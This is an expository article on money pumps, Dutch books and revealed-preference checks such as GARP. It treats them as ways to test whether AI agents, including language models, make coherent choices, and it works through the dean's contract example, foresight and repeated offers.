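# Testing the coherence of AI agents by whether a sequence of choices can exploit them

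## What money pumps and Dutch books are, and what a test built from them contains

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book applies the same idea to beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Philosophers and economists developed both ideas with people in mind. Researchers now also apply them to AI systems, because they can be used to check whether a system's choices are consistent without first deciding what the system should want or which probabilities are correct.

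The word "coherent" has two senses in this literature. In the first, an agent's choices are coherent if some utility function (a scale of how much the agent wants each outcome) or some probability measure fits all of them. In the second, they are coherent if no series of trades or bets, each acceptable to the agent, leaves it with a sure loss. A test by exploitation uses the second sense. It involves the agent under test, meaning the AI system in a stated configuration, and the exploiter, who makes the offers and gains what the agent loses.

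### Preferences and expected utility

To prefer A to B is to rank A above B when comparing the two. What an agent compares are prospects. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A job for certain is a prospect, and so is a lottery ticket. Expected utility theory gives each outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$ and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average:

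$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} u(o)\,p_Y(o)$$

Here $p_X(o)$ is the probability of $o$ under prospect $X$, and $\succsim$ means "at least as preferred as". Preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot when the egg comes with an extra dollar, violates this axiom and has what philosophers call a preferential gap.
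- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Suppose someone takes a sure $1 million over an even chance of $3 million, but takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to both sides, so the switch violates the axiom.
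- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, but would not run any risk of sudden death for the second bar, however tiny the risk, violates it.

A preference cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) breaks transitivity, and no utility function fits it, because $u(A)$ would have to be larger than itself. Cycles can arise from ordinary preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three, so they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

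The theorem that connects the axioms to expected utility does not involve losses, as the essay *There are no coherence theorems* stresses. Showing that an agent who violates an axiom can be made to lose takes a separate argument, the money pump.

### The dean's three contracts

The first published money pump appeared in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, which credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In Gustafsson's retelling, a professor holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500, but he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the title. The dean offers to replace A with C for a $20 bribe, and the professor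 pays. He then pays $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. He ends with the contract he had at the start and $60 less, and the dean can offer him C again.

If he strictly prefers C to A, there should be some amount, perhaps a very small one, that he would give up to get C. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for readers interested in AI, the amount is one penny, which a diner spends going round a cycle of three pizza toppings.

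The exploiter can profit by charging only for the last swap. In the version Gustafsson analyses formally, the first two trades are free and the last one gives the agent A−, a "soured" version of A that is the same except that it is certain to be worse in one respect the agent cares about, usually a small payment. The payment must be small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. If the agent cares only about whole units of something and even one unit is too much, Gustafsson has the exploiter ask for some probability of receiving a unit instead. The exploiter's gain is then uncertain, but it still risks nothing.

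Agents with cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit. Gustafsson also builds money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but these need more elaborate offers and further assumptions. For continuity he has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. The candy-bar eater would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death no matter how small the risk already was, and the exploiter can collect that sum for removing a tiny risk. This is not a sure loss, because the eater still gets a slightly lower risk of death. Some preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms expose the agent to no sure loss, so a test that looks only for sure losses will miss them.

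### Two tickets on the rain

Suppose an agent values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow at $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it does not rain also at $0.60. An exploiter sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Each purchase looks fair to the agent by itself, because a $0.60 ticket with a 0.6 probability of paying $1 has an expected profit of zero. The agent loses because its two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If the agent had valued each ticket at $0.40, the exploiter would have bought both from it for $0.80 and collected $1, making a certain profit of $0.20.

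The idea of a Dutch book goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti, who called degrees of belief incoherent when they are open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that betting prices which violate the probability axioms always allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to one side. A converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, says that prices which obey the axioms never do, given suitable limits on the bets. The loss is guaranteed only if the parties place and settle the bets, so an agent with absurd probabilities that declines to gamble loses nothing.

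Dutch books of this kind constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The professor's probabilities, for example, could be flawless. A tester who wants to examine both beliefs and preferences therefore needs both kinds of offer.

### The parts of a sequential test

In a sequential test, the exploiter makes a series of offers, and the agent carries its holdings from each offer to the next. The designer must specify seven things, all of which appear in the dean's story.

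| Part of the test | In the dean's case |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | A contract together with the professor's money |
| Starting holding | Contract A |
| Offers and their order | C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $20 each |
| What the agent is told | The current offer and nothing about later ones |
| What the agent remembers | The whole conversation |
| How the agent chooses | He compares the contract he holds with the one on offer |
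| What counts as a loss | Holding contract A again with less money |

The outcomes matter because if the professor cared about more than contracts and cash, for example if he enjoyed the haggling, the $60 would have bought him something and the dean's success would be much less clear. The starting holding matters because it fixes what he could have kept. If he had walked in with no contract, he would simply have bought a full professorship for $60. The 1955 text is less exact about the starting holding. Its "Mr. S." has a choice of three jobs, pays a department head $25 twice, and is hearing a third proposal when the story breaks off. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free. Their explicit complaint is that a person with cyclic preferences cannot make a rational choice among the three jobs, because whichever he picks,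 he prefers another.

The dean has to order the trades so that each one offers the professor something they prefer to what they already hold. If the dean had first offered B in exchange for A, the professor would have refused.

What the professor knows matters even more. Gustafsson holds that a money-pump argument is compelling only if the agent knows the entire set-up in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The dean's story, as told, does not meet that standard, and a professor who foresaw all three swaps could escape this pump, though not every pump. The professor can also recognise contract A when it comes back, which an agent with no record of the first swap could not do. For a language model, that record is normally its context, the text it can see when it answers, so a tester who opens a new session for every offer is running a different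 test from one who keeps a single conversation going.

The professor also treats each offer as if it were the only choice he will ever make, a rule philosophers call myopic choice. Someone with the same three preferences who decided beforehand to swap nothing, and stuck to it, would leave with contract A and his $60. The dean's profit therefore depends on both the preferences and the rule.

It is not always obvious what counts as a loss. Suppose the dean had stopped after two swaps. The professor would hold B and be $40 poorer, which by his own ranking is already worse than where he began. But the dean would have given him B in place of the contract he brought in, and might have wanted B back. Gustafsson treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate worry from merely ending up with less than one might have had, and his arguments address the first. He adds that losing money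 one does not care about is not irrational. This is a practical problem in testing an AI agent, because if the payments come out of a budget of points, the tester needs some reason to think that the agent cares about the points.

The rain tickets need a simpler setup. The exploiter can sell both at once, so order and memory don't matter. They matter again when the agent learns something between bets.

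### Three uses of exploitability

People put money pumps and Dutch books to three quite different purposes, and evidence that counts for one may be irrelevant to another.

Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational because, in some possible situation, they would lead an otherwise rational agent to knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. He does not mind if the situation is unlikely, because he thinks being rational should not depend on the situation one happens to be in. In some experiments, people stop before an exploiter has taken all their money. This does not trouble him either, because he thinks people who revise their preferences to escape have learned the lesson. Critics doubt that the mere possibility of a loss is enough to show irrationality. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that there are also "Czech books", in which the same faulty probabilities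 open an agent to a sure gain. The agent with the 60-cent prices would also be willing to sell both rain tickets, taking in $1.20 and owing only $1. To repair the Dutch book argument, Hájek assumes that the agent accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones.

Writers on AI have used the same arguments to predict how advanced systems will behave. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that philosophers conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, while people in AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* suggests that a powerful machine intelligence that never visibly defeats its own purposes must look coherent to human observers. Riley Harris, summarising work by the philosopher Adam Bales, breaks the prediction into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means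 maximising expected utility, and people can predict how an expected-utility maximiser will behave. Bales rejects all three. Even a perfect argument about rationality would not establish the first claim, because a capable system could keep an exploitable preference for years if nobody exploited it.

The remaining use is measurement, with the size of the possible loss as the score. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, searched two years of supermarket records from 494 households for purchases that no stable set of preferences could explain, such as buying one basket when a second was affordable and later, at other prices, buying the second when the first was affordable. Such purchases appeared in 396 households. The share of spending that a trader could have extracted by making the opposite purchases was modest, around 6%, or about $12.80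 of a typical month's $213 food bill, and errors in the recorded prices could have accounted for it. A pass-or-fail test would have failed four in five households without showing that the possible losses were modest. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) also defends the amount one can pump from a consumer as a useful measure of departure from utility maximisation.

Recent papers score language models in a similar way. One check in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies the rain-ticket case directly, testing whether the probabilities a model gives for an event and its complement sum to one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computes the largest profit an exploiter could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. The rain-ticket agent would score 0.10, because it loses $0.20 on two $1 tickets. Across 15 models forecasting stock returns, with 14 related events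 for each stock and day, average scores ran from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. These scores depend on which events are included, because adding events can raise a score but never lower it.

No one offered the agents any trades in these measurements. Echenique and colleagues describe their trader as fictional, and Andrews and Sarkar calculated their profits afterwards, in their main set-up from answers each model gave in separate sessions. Both are static checks of whether a set of separately collected answers fits some utility function or probability measure. In a sequential test, the agent itself has to accept the trades one at a time, based on what it knows and remembers at each point.

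## From representing choices to exploiting them

Economists developed static checks of preferences to analyze household shopping records, and researchers have recently begun running them on language models. Such a check can completely test the coherence of the answers collected.

### Checking a record of purchases

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) opens with a shopper who buys two goods, which we can call rice and beans, in two periods.

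| | Price of rice, beans | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1, $2 | 1 rice, 2 beans | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2, $1 | 2 rice, 1 beans | $5 | $4 |

The shopper buys more of whichever good is more expensive. In week 1 they could have bought the week 2 basket and had a dollar left over, so if they prefer more to less, they must prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, their purchase in week 2 shows that they prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

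To state the general rule, write $p^t$ for the prices in period $t$, $x^t$ for the basket bought then, and $p \cdot x$ for the cost of basket $x$ at prices $p$. A purchase directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if $x^s$ would have cost no more, that is, if $p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t$. Write $x^t \, R \, x^s$ if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, then requires:

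$$x^t \, R \, x^s \;\Rightarrow\; p^s \cdot x^t \;\ge\; p^s \cdot x^s$$

In words, if we can infer from the record that the shopper likes $x^t$ at least as much as $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been cheaper than $x^s$ on the day they bought $x^s$. The rice and beans purchases violate this condition, because each basket was $1 cheaper on the day the shopper bought the other.

Afriat's theorem says that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) Both conditions are also equivalent to a third, which a computer can check directly. There must be a number $u_t$ for each basket, which serves as its utility, and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each period, which serves as the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of periods

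$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

For the shopper, this gives $u_2 - u_1 \le -\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -\lambda_2$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

Afriat's theorem assumes that for every basket there is another one nearby that the shopper likes better. Without this assumption, a utility function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases. The assumption is mild for groceries, but less obviously true of an AI system spending imaginary money.

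GARP either holds or fails, but economists usually want to know how badly it fails. The critical cost efficiency index measures this by counting a comparison only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear, and a perfect score is 1. Here it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost four-fifths as much as the one bought.

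Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose both goods had cost $1 in the first week. The two baskets would then have cost $3 each, and buying the first would show only that the shopper liked it at least as much as the second. Buying the second basket in week 2 for $5, with the first available at $4, would still violate GARP. But setting $e$ even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison and therefore the violation, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that exact ties like this have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question. An agent that can see its earlier choices may not meet the last condition.

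### Turning a violation into money

A trader who knew the shopper's habits could sell them the week 1 basket for $5 while buying the other basket for $4, and do the reverse in week 2. After buying and selling the same two baskets, the trader would be $2 ahead. The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues expresses this profit as a share of spending, here $2 out of $10, or 20%. In the version with the tie it is $1 out of $8, so the index detects a violation that the efficiency index misses. However, a small change in what the agent buys can make the money pump index jump, which is a problem if one wants to train a model to lower it. Echenique and colleagues prefer to summarize the index by its mean or median over all possible cycles of trades, but a comment by Cherchye, De Rock, Smeulders and Spieksma shows that this is computationally hard to calculate for large data sets.

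Lanier and colleagues ask instead for the largest total a trader could take from the whole record. The trader sells the consumer what they want in each period but buys the same baskets in the most profitable order, $\sigma$:

$$\text{total money pump} \;=\; \max_{\sigma} \sum_t p^t \cdot \left(x^t - x^{\sigma(t)}\right)$$

They prove that this total equals the smallest amount the consumer can have overspent under any well-behaved utility function that adds up across periods. In the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up can earn as much per period as one who foresees every purchase.

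The total can be positive even when some utility function fits the choices, because GARP is a weaker requirement than ruling out any such profit. For example, a household might buy two bags of rice at $3 each because guests are coming, and one bag at $1 the week after. These purchases satisfy GARP. But a trader who supplied those bags, while buying one in the first week and two in the second, would make $2. The household could also have saved $2 by buying one bag in the first week and two in the second, but then it would have had only one bag for the guests. Whether it lost anything depends on whether a bag of rice this week counts as the same good as a bag of rice next week.

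### What the collected answers can show

Many tests of language models check a few chosen properties, such as whether three particular comparisons form a cycle. A model can pass all of these tests even though no utility function fits its answers. Andrews argues that theorems like Afriat's avoid this problem because their conditions are both necessary and sufficient. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, a utility function that fits them exists, so no further test of the same choices could show that the model was not maximising one. De Finetti's theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for stated probabilities. A third check covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget among assets that each pay out in one possible state of the world, and the tester works out whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain all the portfolios. Andrews found no one who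 had run that check on a language model.

The argument is sound, and it is useful to testers because none of these checks needs a correct answer to compare against. But it covers only the answers collected, and one more question, or even a rewording of an old one, could expose an inconsistency. Andrews counts inconsistent answers to two wordings of the same problem as a violation, but recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since it is not clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with one playing an investor. Andrews also says that a model can pass every check and have terrible goals.

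The checks on purchases so far have been fairly easy to pass. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, better than people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets, so violations had less chance to appear. A later study by Wen found that assigning the model a persona, such as "economist", substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

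Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms of expected utility more directly in *Sparks of Rationality*. They gave several families of models questions on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored the share of decisions that complied. Models that reasoned in writing before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not. Making a model act frightened or angry, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activations, lowered the score modestly, and stronger interventions lowered it more. They conclude that models that do not reason before answering often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

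In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) got better results from non-thinking models on a narrower task. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, to choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). They asked each question in a fresh session and required a single-letter answer.

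| Check | What a score of 1 means | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Its preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes into another | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If it prefers the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, it prefers the first to the third | 0.857 to 1.000 |
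| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio does not change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Reflexivity | Offered the same portfolio twice, as A and as B, it is equally likely to pick either letter | 0.000 to 0.836 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest transitivity score, which is 0.857 in the paper's table, although the text starts the range at 0.957. A score of 0.857 means that Haiku's choices formed a cycle, the pattern a money pump exploits, in about one in seven of the scored triples. Four models had no cycles. Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness" score, but it measures only whether the model answers with one of the permitted letters. It does not test the completeness axiom, because a model that has to name a letter cannot show a preferential gap.

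The reflexivity scores are the most interesting for anyone planning to trade with these models. A score near zero means that the model almost always picks the same letter when choosing between two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless, since the model gets the same portfolio either way. They also remove the effect of order from the transitivity scores by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to measure underlying preferences, but an exploiter has no reason to do it. If a model favours whichever option comes first when two are nearly equal, an exploiter could list the new option first each time and charge a tiny fee for it, and the model might pay to swap one portfolio for the other and then pay again to swap back. Nobody ran that experiment here, but a model with this bias could pass a static check of transitivity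 and still lose money in a live trade.

### What changes when the agent has to trade

In a sequential test, an agent decides whether to give up something it has, plus a dollar, for something else. Its decision may not match its answer when asked simply which of the two things it prefers. People often value a thing more once they own it, a bias called the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in the reasoning models they studied. An agent with the human bias would refuse some swaps that are improvements according to its separately stated preferences, while an agent with the opposite bias would accept some that are not. Comparisons between things the agent doesn't own would not reveal either bias.

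The agent can also react. It may notice that it has held contract A before, ask why someone keeps offering it trades, or decide after the second fee that it has paid enough. A trader working from a shopping record does not face this, because the shopper has already made every purchase and does not know that the trader exists. So an agent whose separate answers form a cycle may never lose money in practice. An agent whose separate answers form no cycle may still lose money, because each offer in a sequence is a new question, with a new holding and a longer history behind it, and Andrews's guarantee covers only the questions the tester asked.

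Writers on AI have often conflated the two standards. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reviews the theorems they usually cite and finds that none shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to a sure loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to expected utility but does not involve losses. Two related theorems, Savage's (which does not take the agent's probabilities as given) and Bolker–Jeffrey, do not involve losses either. Cox's theorem is only about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

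One reader replied with a small theorem that does start from exploitation. Let $A(v, w)$ be the amount the agent would pay to move from situation $v$ to situation $w$, negative if it would have to be paid. Suppose that no round trip earns an exploiter a profit. Then an agent that would pay to move from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3, must demand money to move from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the exploiter would profit from the full cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The same reader thought the essay's complaint somewhat unfair, because nobody expects a plain English summary to list every assumption of a theorem. Another reader called the title simply wrong and asked for a stronger case against completeness.

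Thornley is right on the narrow point, and the reader's theorem shows how much an argument from exploitation has to assume. The theorem writes $A(v, w)$ as a single number for each pair, which assumes that the agent can put a price on every move. It also assumes that the price depends only on where the agent is and where it would go, not on the date or the path the agent took to its current position. The reader pointed out both assumptions.

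### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Suppose the agent does care how it got there. The things it ranks are then whole histories, including every trade along the way. Now give a history $h$ a utility as follows:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every choice in } h \text{ is the one the agent would in fact make} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whatever the agent does, it brings about a history with utility 1, so it maximises expected utility. The same is true of the professor who paid the dean $60 to get his own contract back, and it would be true of a program that chose at random from a fixed list of random numbers. The function is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do.

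This is the trivial-representation problem, which has played a part in arguments about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that if utility can be assigned to whole histories, maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour, so coherence alone does not make a system goal-directed. Grace (2021) disputes this conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

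A test by exploitation has the same problem, even though it looks for a loss instead of a utility function that fits. An outcome is a loss only if the agent ranks it below another outcome it could have had. In the standard money pump, the agent ends with A−, the soured version of A, when it could have kept A. To call that a loss, the tester has to assume that the agent ranks "A− after three trades" the same as plain A−. An agent that cared about the trades, like a professor who enjoyed the haggling, might rank "A− after three trades" above A.

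Suppose someone likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Each Monday they are back in the red shirt, $2 poorer than a week earlier. They have lost nothing they care about, because they wanted the right colour on the right day and were happy to pay for it. But an observer who recorded only shirts and dollars would mistake the swaps for a money pump.

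The tester can do better by trading tickets for what the person will wear on a single day. Suppose the same person prefers red to green for next Monday, but also prefers yellow to red and green to yellow. They hold a ticket for a red shirt that Monday. They exchange it for a yellow ticket, exchange that for a green one, and then pay $1 to exchange the green ticket for a red one. They have paid a dollar for the shirt they were already going to wear. If the outcome arrives only after all the trades have finished, changing tastes and the pleasures of the moment can no longer explain the payment, though the agent may still care about the trades themselves.

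The same freedom can also keep a tester from detecting a cycle. Gustafsson describes the objection that an agent might prefer A− to B but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". Such an agent refuses the exploiter's last offer and keeps B, so the exploiter never collects the fee, even though the agent still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in ordinary comparisons.

### Which differences may count

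Philosophers have tried to solve this by restricting which differences make two outcomes distinct. John Broome's principle of individuation by justifiers distinguishes two outcomes if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other, so some facts about history count and others don't. Gustafsson discusses Broome's example of a person who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when the mountains were on offer would be cowardly. These preferences are not cyclic if "home, having turned down the mountains" and "home, having turned down Rome" are different outcomes. Under Broome's rule they may be, because a person can reasonably care about cowardice.

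Gustafsson replaces Broome's rule with individuation by rational indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The two rules usually agree. They differ if there are outcomes so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap, meaning it is irrational to prefer either one or to be indifferent. Broome's rule would treat those outcomes as the same because no preference between them is permissible, while Gustafsson's would treat them as different, which seems clearly better.

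Gustafsson's rule faces a problem with the coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar. If two cups taste the same, perhaps rationality requires indifference between them. Under the rule, one lump would then be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would differ from three, which is impossible because identity is transitive. He answers that the drinker can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, by comparing each with the three-lump cup. Only the one-lump cup tastes noticeably different from it.

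The most important question for money pumps is whether an agent may care, for its own sake, about not being pumped. Gustafsson thinks not. He argues that when the last offer arrives, the agent can no longer keep A for free, so that loss is a sunk cost and a preference that depends on it is irrational. He treats a preference for having kept to one's plan in the same way. But he accepts that some facts about the past can matter. In a case from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss, she is indifferent about which child gets the treat. After Abigail wins, she would refuse to give it to Benjamin instead. Gustafsson accepts this preference because the outcomes differ in fairness once Abigail has won the toss.

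Fairness and cowardice therefore count as differences between outcomes, while having been exploited does not. This may be right, but it does not follow from the axioms of expected utility. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory, and Broome argues that without some such restriction the requirements of rationality would have no force. A critic can fairly reply that the money pump argument was supposed to show what is wrong with certain preferences, but now depends on first deciding which preferences are acceptable.

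Both rules concern what an agent may rationally care about, but someone testing an AI system needs to know what that system does care about. If the system refuses the last trade because it dislikes having been exploited, the tester has no loss to record, whether or not the dislike is rational.

The tester can therefore stipulate which outcomes count, for example only the final contract and the final balance. The result is then conditional. If the agent cares about nothing else, it has paid for a contract it could have kept for free. How informative this is depends on the evidence that the agent cares about nothing else, and some of that evidence is easy to collect. The tester can offer the whole round trip as a package, in which the agent makes three swaps, ends with the contract it started with, and pays $60. An agent that accepts either enjoys the swaps or does not mind losing the money,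 so the pump shows little about its coherence. If the agent rejects the package but then makes the same three swaps one at a time, it is hard to argue that it valued the round trip. A defender could still say that the agent likes swaps only when it makes them one by one. No test can exclude that, but the defender would need some independent reason to believe it.

### Whether the agent values the money

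Every version of the test also needs a currency that the agent wants to keep. Experimenters can usually assume this with human subjects, but not with a language model. Tak and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen-3-8B, to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30, and printed its reasoning. The model wrote that it might be unable to answer because, as an AI, it had no preferences and could not receive money. It concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but then gave the $30 as its answer. One transcript proves little about models in general, but it shows that a model can pick the larger sum for reasons unrelated to wanting it.

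The perfect monotonicity scores in Buchanan and Foster are open to the same doubt. All twelve models favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. They may have had a stable preference for money, or they may have recognised what a sensible investor would say. Both explanations predict the same answers on a questionnaire, but they could predict different behaviour when the payments come out of a budget that the agent needs for something else, such as computing time for a task it is working on. A tester would have better evidence of a real loss if the agent made an effort to save that budget in other situations, and if it refused a direct offer to swap A for A−.

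When an agent handles someone else's money, the owner's losses help settle whether the trades did harm. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use cyclic choices to extract wealth from the person who delegated the decision. That person has lost $60 whether or not the agent enjoyed the trades. A test based on the owner's losses is easier to justify and probably more useful to the owner, but it measures something other than coherence. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still lose the owner's money because it gives no weight to the owner's balance.

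## How far ahead the agent looks

Two agents can have the same preferences and get different results from the same exploiter, because one of them looks further ahead. The dean's three contracts are enough to show this. A is still the full professorship, B the associate and C the assistant, and A− is A minus a $20 fee, which the dean now charges for only one trade. The professor's preferences, which stay the same throughout, are

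$$A \succ B \succ C \succ A, \qquad A \succ A^- \succ B, \qquad C \succ A^-$$

where $X \succ Y$ means that he prefers X to Y.

### The standard pump

The professor starts with A. The dean offers him C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and stops making offers as soon as the professor refuses one. The decision tree, a diagram of every choice he may face in order, has three choice nodes. He ends with A if he refuses the first offer, C after one trade, B after two, and A− after three.

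If he chooses myopically, he prefers the new contract to the old one at every node, so he accepts all three offers and ends with A−.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best without asking whether he will stick to it. With cyclic preferences it is unclear which plan looks best, because each of the four endings is worse than some other. Gustafsson therefore uses a rule that rejects an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This eliminates A−, because A beats it and also beats B, the only ending A− beats. The other three survive, so the professor may set out to get B and accept the first two trades. The only endings then left are B and A−, and he prefers A−, so he pays. He could also have aimed for A or C and stopped there, so naive choice doesn't always lead to the loss.

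A professor who knows the whole tree can use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices, starting from the last, and choosing now in the light of them. At the third node he would take A−, because he prefers it to B. Accepting B at the second node would therefore lead to A−, and since he prefers C to A−, he would refuse. Accepting C at the first node would therefore leave him with C, which he prefers to A. So he accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and leaves with the assistant professorship and all his money. (This reasoning assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what he can still reach from it.)

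His preferences are still cyclic, but the dean has made no profit. The dean cannot detect the cycle, because someone who liked C best, A next and B least would have made the same two choices.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), shows that this escape works generally if a refusal ends the trading. An agent using backward induction knows where its first trade will lead, and makes it only if it prefers that result to what it already holds. The dean would fail even if the professor preferred A− to C, because the professor would foresee himself making all three trades and would refuse the first.

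He needs to look only one offer past the current one, not through the whole tree. At the first node he sees that he would go on to swap C for B. He prefers A to B, so he refuses and keeps A.

### Offers that come back

In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a persistent exploiter can exploit agents with foresight. If the professor refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next stage. The professor knows that there are exactly three stages. In the original version every trade carries a fee, but one fee on the swap from B to A is enough.

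The professor's final contract now depends only on how many offers he accepts.

| Trades made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final contract | A | C | B | A− |

He prefers each of these endings to the one before it, so at the last stage he will accept whatever the dean offers. At the second stage he knows he will make one more trade. If he holds C, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. If he still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he also accepts. At the first stage he foresees that he will make both later trades whatever he does, so accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. He accepts, and ends up paying $20 for the contract he already had, even though he foresaw this outcome.

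The argument works for a cycle of any length and any known number of offers. Let $h_n$ be the agent's holding after $n$ trades, and suppose it always prefers $h_{n+1}$ to $h_n$, whatever fees it has already paid. If it has made $k$ trades and will accept all $m$ offers that follow the current one, then

$$\text{accepting leads to } h_{k+m+1}, \qquad \text{refusing leads to } h_{k+m}$$

and it accepts. The same comparison applies to an agent that looks only a few offers ahead and treats the last one it can see as final. With this tree, then, the dean can exploit a myopic professor, a fully foresighted one, and anyone in between.

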